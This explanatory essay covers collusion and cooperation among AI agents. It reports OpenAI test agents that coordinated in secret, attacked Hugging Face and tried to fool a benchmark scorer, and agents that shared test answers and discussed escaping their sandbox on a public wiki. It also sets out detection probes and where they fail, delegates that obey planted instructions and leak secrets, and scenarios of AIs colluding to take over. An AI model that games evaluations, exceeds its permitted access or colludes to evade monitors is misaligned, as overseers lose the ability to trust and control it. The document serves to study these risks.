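The experiment covers a single game and includes only pairs that began to collude within ten episodes. Slower pairs might stop colluding more easily. The agents could also see their whole history, which agents that work for months would not be able to do. *PROVE* tries a different remedy by training the agents themselves to reject work they haven't verified. It reports no detectable drop in task success, and warns that training on outcomes alone would recreate the incentive that caused the collusion.

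### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

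OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them discovered they could leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

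Many of these agents had been given an impossible task. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents therefore looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents organised themselves on a considerable scale. An agent that METR calls PHASEONE[big] took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task but a smaller budget, then sent hundreds of assignments to others. It issued about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. When the attack began, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined.

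The agents also invented rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When a file disappeared and its owner did not answer, another agent looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. The rules sometimes failed, as when one agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

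The agents also had trouble telling who had sent a message, as would any group of agents that can't inspect one another. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so others could check that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. At least 19 agents published keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

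### Did the agents make sacrifices for one another?

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to run dangerous experiments. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose and that its help would save hundreds of others. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in these experiments.

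The agents seem to have been most willing to help when they had little to lose, and the recruiters looked for agents in that position. An agent known as 49903 proposed that agents who had finished their own tasks run an experiment to send the others information about the scorer. By then, they could no longer benefit from it themselves. Several agents tried it. When 49903 was about to finish, it prepared a more ambitious version but deleted it after estimating that it might pose a risk of more than 20 percent to its own task and would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

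Cooperation was also easier for this group than it is for rivals, because one agent's success did not reduce another's score and a trick that worked for one would probably have worked for all. An agent could still have read the board and contributed nothing, like a player in CoopEval who puts nothing into the shared pot, so the contributions are evidence of cooperation. But they don't show that the same agents would keep a bargain with a competitor. In Vending-Bench, where models competed for the same customers, they broke many of their truces.

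METR's findings are consistent with several explanations of why the agents helped one another. Copies of the same model working on similar tasks share much of their context, and agents often understood messages that seemed too cryptic for an outsider. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. METR did not investigate this training because it was outside the agreed scope. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. Any of these could lead an agent to cooperate without calculating that it would benefit. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same tasks to a mixed group of models from different developers, or to models not trained to collaborate.

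It is also unclear how much the cooperation achieved. METR believes that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone, but by 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer. The agents wasted part of their effort because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so a method the group had found within hours would have been enough. Hundreds of agents spent days on the problem without discovering this. Their close communication did not prevent the error and may have spread it.

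The investigators had unusually good evidence, including the agents' private reasoning and, by their estimate, a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They warn that it made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

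### The message board on a German wiki

A second case became public in September 2026, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Reuters reported that the researchers were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity when, in late August, they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names the agents had chosen themselves.

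According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the agents used the wiki to exchange answers to a timed test and to discuss how to get around their restrictions. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes the test as some kind of web research benchmark, while Ars Technica thought it was probably a test of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) soon reported that agents had reached twelve more websites.

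The evidence here is weaker than in the Hugging Face case. The researchers worked from outside the company, so they could see what the agents posted but not the reasoning behind it. The link to OpenAI rests partly on how the agents described themselves, although OpenAI's spokesperson did not deny the link when discussing the German activity with Reuters. The spokesperson said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. The number of agents is also uncertain, because one agent could have used several names or several agents could have shared one.

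Sharing answers is a modest form of cooperation. If each agent received its own score, an agent that posted an answer gave up little more than the time it took. The agents may have hoped for answers in return, or they may have been trained into a habit of helping other agents, and it's unclear from the posts alone which is true. The motive matters little to the company running the test, because scores that agents get by pooling answers no longer measure what one agent can do.

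The agents in both incidents cooperated without contracts, deposits or any outside enforcement, and in far larger numbers than any human cartel has. However, they were deceiving a scorer and had no prize to divide among themselves.

### Detecting collusion from inside the models

The agents in both incidents left a written record, but agents could also collude through signals that look innocent in a transcript. An overseer would then need to find evidence elsewhere. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They trained probes, simple formulas that use one agent's activations to score how likely that agent is to be colluding.

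The overseer then has to combine the scores, because collusion involves a group and the overseer doesn't know which agents belong to it. With n agents, there are 2<sup>n</sup> − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, or 1,013 for ten agents. If only two of the ten collude, averaging all ten scores dilutes the signal, so it is better to look at the highest scores. If all ten collude and each score rises only slightly, the average works better. No known statistical method is best in every such case, and Rose and colleagues found none that did best on all their tasks.

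To test the detectors, they built a benchmark called NARCBench, in three parts:

- The core consists of 50 scenarios in which a committee of agents deliberates and some members may be colluding. Rose and colleagues trained the probes on these.
- The transfer part has six quite different kinds of scenario, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting the framing of news.
- In the last part, agents play blackjack, and colluding players count cards and signal to each other through moves that everyone can see.

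Blackjack is the hardest part to judge from transcripts alone. Language models acting as monitors could not separate the colluding games from the honest ones unless they had seen examples. Even with examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. The best probe method for each of four open-weight models scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5.

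In all three parts, the researchers had instructed the agents to collude. The probes worked only partially when Rose and colleagues applied them to other people's experiments, in which collusion had emerged without instructions. Overseers most need the probes for this uninstructed collusion. In one of these experiments, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

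A high AUROC can also hide poor performance in practice. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reran the NARCBench code on the transfer part and found that the best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85. When the alarm was set so that only 1 percent of honest runs triggered it, the probes caught 17 to 23 percent of the colluding runs. This estimate is uncertain because each part of the benchmark has at most 36 honest runs, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate allows no false alarms.

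If 100 out of 10,000 runs involved collusion, a detector that caught 20 percent of them at that setting would find 20 and raise 99 false alarms, so about five in every six alarms would be wrong. It could still help choose which transcripts a person should read. But agents that know about the detector may be harder to catch. Rose and colleagues cite later work in which the agents knew that someone was monitoring them. Probes trained on the core scenarios still ranked most colluding runs above honest ones, but the share caught at a fixed alarm setting could fall sharply. The overseer also needs access to the agents' activations, which a company has for its own agents but usually not for a competitor's.

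## How could agreements among AI agents protect people?

Agreements among AI agents could help people when competition between the agents would harm them. Agents might promise one another to keep spending on human welfare, or to keep laws that cover people as well as agents. They might also negotiate on people's behalf, or unite against an agent that threatens them. But agents can also cooperate at people's expense, which is why overseers look for collusion.

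### A pact to keep spending on people

Suppose agent A spends part of its income on human welfare, such as food and medicine for people who can no longer earn a wage, and therefore grows by 9 percent a year. Its rival B spends nothing on people and grows by 10 percent. If they start at the same size, A will be (1.09/1.10)<sup>t</sup> times as large as B after t years. That is about 40 percent of B's size after 100 years and about 1 percent after 500.

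A grows more than 5,000-fold in the first century, so it doesn't become poor. But B can increasingly outbid A for land and energy, or defeat it in a war, and the share of the world's resources spent on people shrinks towards zero.

If A and B both bind themselves to the same spending, both grow by 9 percent a year and neither falls behind. The pact has to cover newcomers, because newcomers broke up many human cartels. A newcomer that starts at 1 percent of A's size would need about 500 years to catch up if it grew by 10 percent a year, so the signatories would have plenty of time to notice it. At 15 percent a year, it would need only about 86 years. The pact also has to cover every copy of each agent. A levy on something every agent needs, such as electricity, might be easier to enforce than a promise from each agent.

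In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the worry behind this example, that an agent that gives up power to do good is more likely to lose to its competitors. Carlsmith expects people to become uncompetitive at almost all kinds of work. Human values could still shape the future if capable AI agents worked to advance them, much as parents can keep their children safe by hiring a security guard. But those agents would have to keep up with agents that worked to advance other values.

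Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that he thinks people too often confuse. In one, competition leaves all the competitors worse off than they could have been, as in an arms race. All of them would welcome an agreement, and he is optimistic that they could often reach one. The spending pact addresses this problem if A and B both want people to do well and would cut their spending only for fear of falling behind.

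The other problem is that some values may give their holders an advantage. Many people who think about the long-term future have assumed they don't, because an agent with good values can copy whatever strategy works for its rivals and use the gains differently. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. If this is right, A wouldn't need a pact. It could spend nothing on people for 100 years, grow by 10 percent a year like B, and end up with about two and a half times as much to spend on them. But people who need food now can't wait a century. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail human bodies among the ways the assumption might fail.

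His main example is an agent he calls locust-like, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Even an agent that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would avoid such waste, and would agree with its rivals to avoid it. A locust-like agent has no reason to agree, because the pact would take away the only thing it wants. If B is such an agent, A can't solve the problem by bargaining.

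The other agents would then have to stop B by force, or stop anyone from building it. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating agents with such values, and enforced limits on reproduction, space colonisation and military power. He finds these measures frightening because whoever enforced them could become a tyrant or suppress all experiment and growth. He still thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this control.

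One commenter on the talk thinks it would matter less. If defenders have the advantage in space, agents with good values could keep what they hold, however fast the locusts spread elsewhere. The commenter puts the chance of this at about 80 percent, and so expects leaving locust-like agents alone to lose about 20 percent of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of people who claim to know how space warfare would go. He also doubts a world of locust-like agents would necessarily be worthless, because consciousness may come with any mind intelligent enough to reflect on itself.

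### Laws that agents keep for their own sake

A spending pact requires agents that care about people, but Robin Hanson argued that people could be safe even among agents that don't, as long as those agents obey the law.

*Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for one where they could prosper without being robbed or killed, rather than study how its citizens answer surveys about values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way. While robots are about as capable as people, people should want productive partners who settle disputes in court. Once robots are far more capable, people will be like retirees abroad, who have few skills to offer and mainly need the local law to protect their savings. The world would be so rich by then that even modest savings would buy a comfortable life.

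The protection depends on AI agents using the same law among themselves as they use with people. They would need some law to protect their property from one another, and they might hesitate to weaken it by robbing people. Suppose agents own 99 percent of everything and people own 1 percent. If the agents took people's share, they would gain that 1 percent, but they might also destroy confidence in property rights and start fighting among themselves. If they would lose half of what they own in such a breakdown, the theft would lose them more than it gained on average whenever it made a breakdown more than 2 percent likely.

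Wei Dai replied to Hanson in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that if AI agents can merge their goals, they will have no reason to use laws among themselves, let alone the laws they use with people. In the example, a single merged agent would have nobody left to fight, so it could take people's 1 percent at no risk. Dai concluded that trying to preserve human legal institutions into the age of AI would probably be futile if agents could merge their goals.

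His reply depends on agents being able to merge easily and on nearly all of them doing so. If merging stopped at five large agents, they would still need rules for dealing with one another. Millidge points out that agents that don't care about paperclips won't join a mind that does, so a merged mind would need values that all its members could accept. If some members insisted on protecting people, the merged mind might do so without any law. But people's safety would then depend on the values of AI agents, which Hanson hoped to avoid.

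Hanson's readers raised other objections. One asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that no law protects the weak unless it also prevents anyone from gaining central control. Another pointed out that engineers who can make robots value obeying the law can presumably give them other good values too.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a blog post replying to Hanson, grants that people can trade happily without sharing tastes, but argues that a person would gain far more from a world economy devoted to pleasing them than they ever could by trading with it. Law could still be a useful safeguard for people who tried to give agents good values and failed.

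### Delegates that negotiate for people

AI agents could help people sooner by bargaining for them. Human negotiators often miss deals that would benefit both sides, and a good AI agent might find more of them.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours that were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. In each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two each decided whether to accept. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of optional help from the same language model. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plans, and a delegate made moves for the player.

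Groups without AI in an earlier study had achieved 0.537 of the largest possible total gain. Access to a delegate raised this by 0.084, while the adviser and the coach made almost no difference. The evidence for the delegate is suggestive at best, because the result was statistically significant by itself but not after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help. Turns also lasted only 60 seconds, and the model took about ten seconds to answer, which left people little time to consider its advice.

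Zhu and colleagues think the delegate did better because people couldn't weaken its offers. People tended to prefer cautious swaps that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip, and they edited the adviser's suggestions to match. The delegates didn't seem to profit at other players' expense. In games with delegates, accepted offers that people made on their own created an average joint gain of 3.11, compared with about 2.7 in the other games. Since players chose when to delegate, some of this difference may come from which turns they kept for themselves. Yet only 19 percent of participants said they would choose the delegate if they played again, while 44 percent preferred the adviser, with many wanting to stay in control.

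Their caution may be sensible, because delegates often fail the people they represent. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated principal. To succeed, a model had to reach an acceptable deal, or walk away if none was possible, while respecting the principal's limit, asking for approval when required and keeping the principal's secrets. The models' success rates ranged from 6 to 75 percent. A simple program with fixed rules succeeded 92 percent of the time, though its designer knew how the scenarios had been built. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48 percent broke at least one duty to the principal.

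Models often revealed the worst terms their principal would accept, in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations depending on the model. Even the best model told an internet company that its client would not settle for less than $145, and it got $145. When Liu added one such sentence to the fixed-rule program's messages, the program's share of the available gain fell from 0.70 to zero. Liu's simulated opponents always exploited such a slip, but today's language models often fail to. Models also obeyed instructions that the other side planted in its messages, in 5 to 57 percent of attempts. One model handed over its client's passport number and home address to satisfy a fake compliance check.

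Liu tried simple fixes on one model, with limited success. Code that blocked unauthorised deals prevented nearly all of them, but it couldn't stop the model from giving away secrets in conversation. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. Liu tested no frontier models and switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the best current agents would probably make better delegates.

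Better models create a different problem, since not everyone will have the best one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents built on its Claude models spent a week buying and selling for employees in the company's San Francisco office. One aim was to see whether stronger models would have an advantage. According to Liu, model quality affected prices in this experiment and in another Anthropic pilot, and the *Project Deal* users didn't notice. A person with a weak agent could therefore lose money in every negotiation without knowing it.

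*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, warns that stronger coordination could make their agreements harder for people to oversee or interrupt. An agent also protects only whoever it represents. If the agents of all the landlords in a city faithfully served their employers by agreeing to raise rents, the tenants would be worse off.

### A majority that stops a harmful agent

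Some people will probably build harmful agents, by mistake or on purpose. Millidge argues that if most other agents are well aligned, meaning they want broadly what people want them to want, they will have strong reasons to band together against a harmful one. Their values wouldn't need to be identical, only similar enough that they would all want to stop it.

He compares this to what happens in nature when one species spreads rapidly. Other species then gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Plankton have competed fiercely for the same sunlight for a very long time, and no single kind has eliminated the rest. (The comparison shows that competition can preserve variety, but the plankton that survive have no concern for anyone else.)

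In an alliance of agents, as in an alliance of states, each member would rather let the others do the fighting. Suppose ten well-aligned agents each have a strength of 10 and a harmful agent has a strength of 45. No single agent could stop it, but any five together could. If the agents were about as reliable as states have been, and each independently kept its promise half the time, at least five would turn up 62 percent of the time. If each kept its promise three-quarters of the time, that would rise to 98 percent. Deposits or binding contracts could raise the chance further.

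The agents' independence matters a great deal because many agents are copies of the same few models and share the same flaws. If all ten agents ran on one model, and that model had a 10 percent chance of siding with the harmful agent, the alliance would fail 10 percent of the time, however many members it had. In the attack on Hugging Face, nearly all the agents were copies of a single model, and most of those on the message board joined in. A well-aligned majority would have refused or raised the alarm. An alliance would be safer if its members came from different developers, though models trained on similar data may still share some flaws.

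Superior numbers also don't help against an agent that needs very little strength to do enormous harm. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives the extreme case of an agent that could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would destroy everything it reached. An engineered disease is a more familiar example. The alliance couldn't defeat such an attacker afterwards, so it would have to prevent the attack by watching everyone all the time.

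An alliance that could do this would itself be dangerous. Its members would decide who counted as harmful, and might include anyone who tried to shut an agent down in that group. Millidge also thinks a successful coalition could keep growing, as more agents found it better to join than stay outside, until it amounted to a single mind with no rivals to restrain it.

### The danger of fixing values too early

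A pact strong enough to stop values from drifting could also stop them from improving. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They describe three things that such an institution would have to do:

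1. It has to preserve its values exactly. It could store them in AI minds that can judge new situations, with copies in many places and software that corrects any errors in the data.
2. It has to keep acting on them. For important decisions, it could start up a fresh copy of an original AI system, whose values had had no time to drift, or take a majority vote among many copies.
3. It has to survive its enemies. If it began with overwhelming economic and military power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent them from building a rival.

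They are least sure about the second step, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the intended values or rule out every source of drift. They also claim only that such an institution would be possible, and don't say how likely anyone is to build one. But AI would remove several of the causes that ended past regimes. Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Generals and police sometimes change sides. An AI system needn't age, and a government that relied on loyal AI systems wouldn't need human soldiers.

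The same technology could enforce the spending pact. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise between them, and then give those systems the military power to impose it. That would solve the commitment problem that Fearon describes, but it would enforce a bad compromise just as reliably. If the great powers of 1700 had made such a pact, it would probably have protected slavery. A pact on human welfare could similarly leave out animals or AI systems that later turned out to have feelings, or define welfare so narrowly that people were fed and housed but had no say in anything.

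The pact could continue unless the parties vote to change it, which would avoid a fixed deadline. If it instead expired after, say, 50 years unless the parties signed it again, each agent would have a reason to prepare for a return to open competition, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. Agents that had grown stronger in the meantime could also demand better terms for signing again.

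The parties then have to decide how hard the pact should be to change. If every party has to agree, any one of them can block an improvement forever. If a simple majority is enough, six agents out of ten can end the protection of people. Requiring two votes 20 years apart would guard against a brief change of mood, but not against the slow erosion the pact was meant to prevent. The parties must also decide who gets votes and how many. If each agent has one vote, an agent could win by copying itself, and if votes are proportional to wealth, the agents whose wealth grows fastest would gradually take control.

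No voting rule can show whether the agents have learned something about ethics or merely drifted. The parties could let a stored copy of an original AI system judge each amendment, but the copy would tend to reject whatever the founders would have rejected, including changes that later generations had good reasons to want.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to resist every influence except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They also point out that a society could first make itself stable for a few decades, keep thinking about what it wants, and settle more as it became more confident. This would leave time to correct early mistakes. However, once monitoring and enforcement were in place, extending the arrangement would take few extra resources, so a group in power during an early period might be tempted to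 make its own views permanent.

A narrow pact would reduce the risk. The agents could bind themselves permanently to a minimum share of spending on people and to counting all their copies, both of which inspectors could measure, and let each generation of people decide how to use the money. The minimum share could still turn out to be wrong, but a mistake about an amount is less serious than a mistake about what is worth having. People could rely on this arrangement only if they could still make the agents honour their decisions.

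## When would AI agents leave people out of their agreements?

AI agents will agree to spend money on people only if they have some reason to include them. Agents that care about people already have one. Other agents will deal with people only if people can offer something the agents need and make promises the agents can check.

People have plenty to offer AI agents today. They own the computers, the power stations and the land, they do most physical work, and they can switch agents off. But their promises are harder to trust, because people have no source code that an agent could inspect to predict whether they will keep them.

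### Promises that people can back up

DUPOC, the program that cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will, would defect against every human, because it can't read a person's mind to prove what they will do. People usually make up for this with institutions. A company publishes audited accounts, a parliament passes its laws in public, and a court that has enforced contracts for a century gives strangers some reason to expect it to enforce the next one. An AI agent could study such records more thoroughly than any human lawyer. But the records show only what an institution has done so far, and a parliament that lets AI agents own property can later vote to tax it away.

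People can use the same commitment devices that agents use. They can pay a deposit into a smart contract, or let a program on an attested chip control an account. These devices work for payments, but not for the promise an AI agent might want most, which is that nobody will shut it down or retrain it, because many people in many places could break that promise.

An AI delegate could bargain for a person and let other agents inspect it. Those agents would also want proof that its owner can't overrule it, so a delegate that is easier for them to trust is harder for its owner to control. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that people may adopt AI agents to gain an advantage over competitors, which could make conflicts faster and larger. Even if agents solved human cooperation problems, they might have harder ones of their own, just as adults can stop children from fighting and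 still fight each other.

### A division among two AI agents and humanity

Suppose A and B are AI agents and humanity acts as a single third party. The table shows what each group could produce in a year without the others.

| Group | A and B can't trust each other | A and B can trust each other |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 2 | 2 |
| Humanity alone | 1 | 1 |
| One AI agent and humanity | 5 | 5 |
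| A and B | 4 | 8 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |

The three produce the most when they all work together, which gives them 10 to divide. The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving.

If A and B can't trust each other, they can make only 4 without humanity, so humanity can get as much as 6. A and B then have 2 each and would gain nothing by leaving together. If humanity took 7, they would have only 3 to share and would do better by leaving.

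If A and B can trust each other, they can make 8 without humanity, so together they won't accept less than 8. The total is still 10, which leaves humanity at most 2. People are as productive as before, but the agents now have a better alternative to working with them.

But distrust between the agents doesn't guarantee people a good deal. A division that gives each agent 4.5 and humanity 1 is in the core in both cases. Humanity and one agent get 5.5 between them, and they would make only 5 if they left.

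The Shapley value is a better guide to what humanity might expect. It gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the three could join. Humanity adds 1 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second. If it joins last, it adds 6 when the agents can't trust each other and 2 when they can. Its average therefore falls from 3.33 to 2 when the agents learn to trust each other.

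People are in a stronger position if a single agent gains a lot by working with them. Suppose either agent could make 7 with humanity instead of 5. If the agents can't trust each other, neither can hold out for more than 3, because the other agent and humanity would leave and make 7. Humanity then gets at least 4. If the agents can trust each other, the core is empty, meaning that under any division some pair could do better by leaving. The two agents would need 8 between them to stay, but neither can have more than 3. The outcome may then depend on which pair can make a binding agreement fastest, which would favour the two agents if they can check each other's promises more easily than human ones.

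The agents would leave people out altogether if they could make more than 9 by themselves. People would then add less than the 1 they can make alone, so no payment would suit both sides.

All of this assumes that nobody takes humanity's share by force, so humanity can always keep 1 if it refuses a deal. If A and B could seize that 1 and lose only 0.2 doing so, they could get 8.8 without humanity's consent. Humanity would then get between 0 and 1.2.

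### Yudkowsky's claim that people can't take part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, would learn to trust one another. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people can't take part in their coordination schemes, partly because people can't reason reliably about the superintelligences' code. If there were twenty superintelligences with different goals, he would expect them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

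A person who can't tell what an agent will do can't make their cooperation depend on it the way the code-reading programs can. They can only cooperate or defect unconditionally, and PrudentBot would defect against them in either case.

Yudkowsky also expects attempts to play AI systems off against each other to fail. Suppose an AI system with a hidden goal of making staples designs a machine, and people ask a second system, with a hidden goal of making paperclips, to check it. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker could verify that commitment, it would have a reason to approve a design that lets the two of them take over.

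People could offer the checker a reward for reporting the plot. If the takeover would succeed with probability s, and failure would leave the checker with nothing, approving the design is worth s/2 of the universe to it. The reward must be worth more than that, and the checker must believe it will receive it. People would have to offer nearly half the universe if s is 0.9, but only about half a percent if s is 0.01. They therefore need to make a plot unlikely to succeed, because they can't realistically offer more than a plotter that is confident of winning.

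Two AI systems don't need similar goals to collude, because each would prefer an even chance of controlling everything to the certainty that people will switch it off. The exception is a pair with exactly opposite goals. If one wanted as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible, anything that helped one would harm the other equally, so they would have nothing to trade. But nobody can train a large network's goals precisely enough to rely on opposite goals to prevent collusion.

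Human rivals have cooperated against weaker parties before. In 1884 and 1885, European governments that distrusted one another met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African territory, without inviting any African rulers. A commenter on *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* imagines the leader of a developing country trying to play two industrial powers against each other. The powers understand each other better than the leader understands either of them, so they see through the scheme.

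People left out of the agreements might still be treated well. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out that cats have been very successful at getting people to feed them, stroke them and pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats cannot influence that decision.

Yudkowsky's claim is strongest for agreements that depend on reading code. It assumes that superintelligences will be able to read each other's code, which the work on backdoors gives some reason to doubt. Many useful deals don't require reading code. For example, a person can sell electricity to an agent they don't understand if the money is in escrow. People could therefore remain trading partners even if agents shut them out of the agreements that set the terms of trade.

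### Would the agents hold together?

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that people can prevent AI systems from colluding. Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people use advanced AI as a collection of specialised services instead of building a single agent with goals of its own. Several competing systems would propose plans, others would criticise those plans, and people would choose among them. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from part of that report, lists the conditions that help or hinder collusion.

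| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They differ, and some have opposing goals |
| Any two can communicate freely | Messages pass through a few limited channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little |
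| All of them know these facts | They lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler argues that the conditions in the right-hand column are practical and often desirable anyway. Developers who want good answers already have reasons to use varied systems and independent critics. They can also apply a fixed model to successive problems without carrying memory from one to the next.

If one refusal is enough to expose a plot, having more critics can make the plot much less likely to succeed. With twenty independent critics, each 90 percent likely to join in, it would succeed only 12 percent of the time. If all twenty were copies of one model and always made the same decision, it would succeed 90 percent of the time. Having many agents wasn't enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack didn't need every agent to take part.

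Drexler claims that collusion is fragile under conditions that are natural to create, but not that it is impossible. He thinks critics would need something like a theorem to dismiss the approach, and they don't have one. He hasn't proved, however, that a superintelligence couldn't get a message past the barriers. Keeping systems opaque to one another should help prevent collusion, since simulated programs needed a certain level of transparency before they cooperated.

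Another objection is that a less careful developer could build a single powerful agent. Drexler replies that people could first use the safer systems to plan and build defences so strong that a dangerous agent built later could achieve little, whatever it planned. This requires the careful developers to have a large enough lead.

His proposal deals mainly with systems that people own and arrange, and much less with agents that run businesses, choose their own partners and talk to whomever they like.

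### Giving AI agents something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law let advanced, independent AI agents of that kind make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. They think these rights would make people safer, and they don't claim that the agents are conscious or deserve the rights.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people another reason to act against it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma with much larger stakes. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one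 attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

Threatening to punish the agent doesn't help, because an agent that expects people to shut it down has nothing to lose. A right not to be shut down doesn't help much either, since people gain nothing from honouring it and could withdraw it later. People and the agent also can't make an enforceable contract not to attack each other, because whoever won the war would control or destroy the courts.

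They could enforce small contracts, however. An agent might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and then make another such deal. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack. Agents that owned property could also lose it in court.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required. But it could defeat their argument. If each side values the next trade at δ times the current one, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an agent would have to value next year at least about 80 percent as much as this year. A less patient agent would attack no matter how long trade could last.

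Human defences reduce how patient an agent must be to prefer peace to attacking. If an off-switch had a 40 percent chance of stopping an attack and leaving the agent with nothing, attacking would be worth 3,000, and the agent would have to value next year only about 69 percent as much as this year. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI agents took over, which would hurt the agents much more than it would hurt people.

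Even when peace is worth more than a successful attack, each side may attack because it expects the other to. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to an agent, the agent does better by attacking when it thinks people are more than 50 percent likely to attack. If peace is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights before AI agents are dangerous. People could take everything that weak agents produce, so agreeing to pay them instead would be a believable sign that people intend to cooperate.

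They acknowledge that an agent could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared or needed people. They would make agents' rights conditional on duties, such as not improving themselves without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. They would also deny agents the rights to privacy and to copy themselves, because agents that could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves might lose their incentive to keep the peace.

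The worry about copies resembles the problem in the three-party example. Contracts give each agent a reason to trade with people, but agents that trust one another can agree among themselves on what to pay. Rights could make such agreements easier, since agents that own property, choose their partners and repeatedly deal with each other meet several of the conditions that Drexler wants to avoid.

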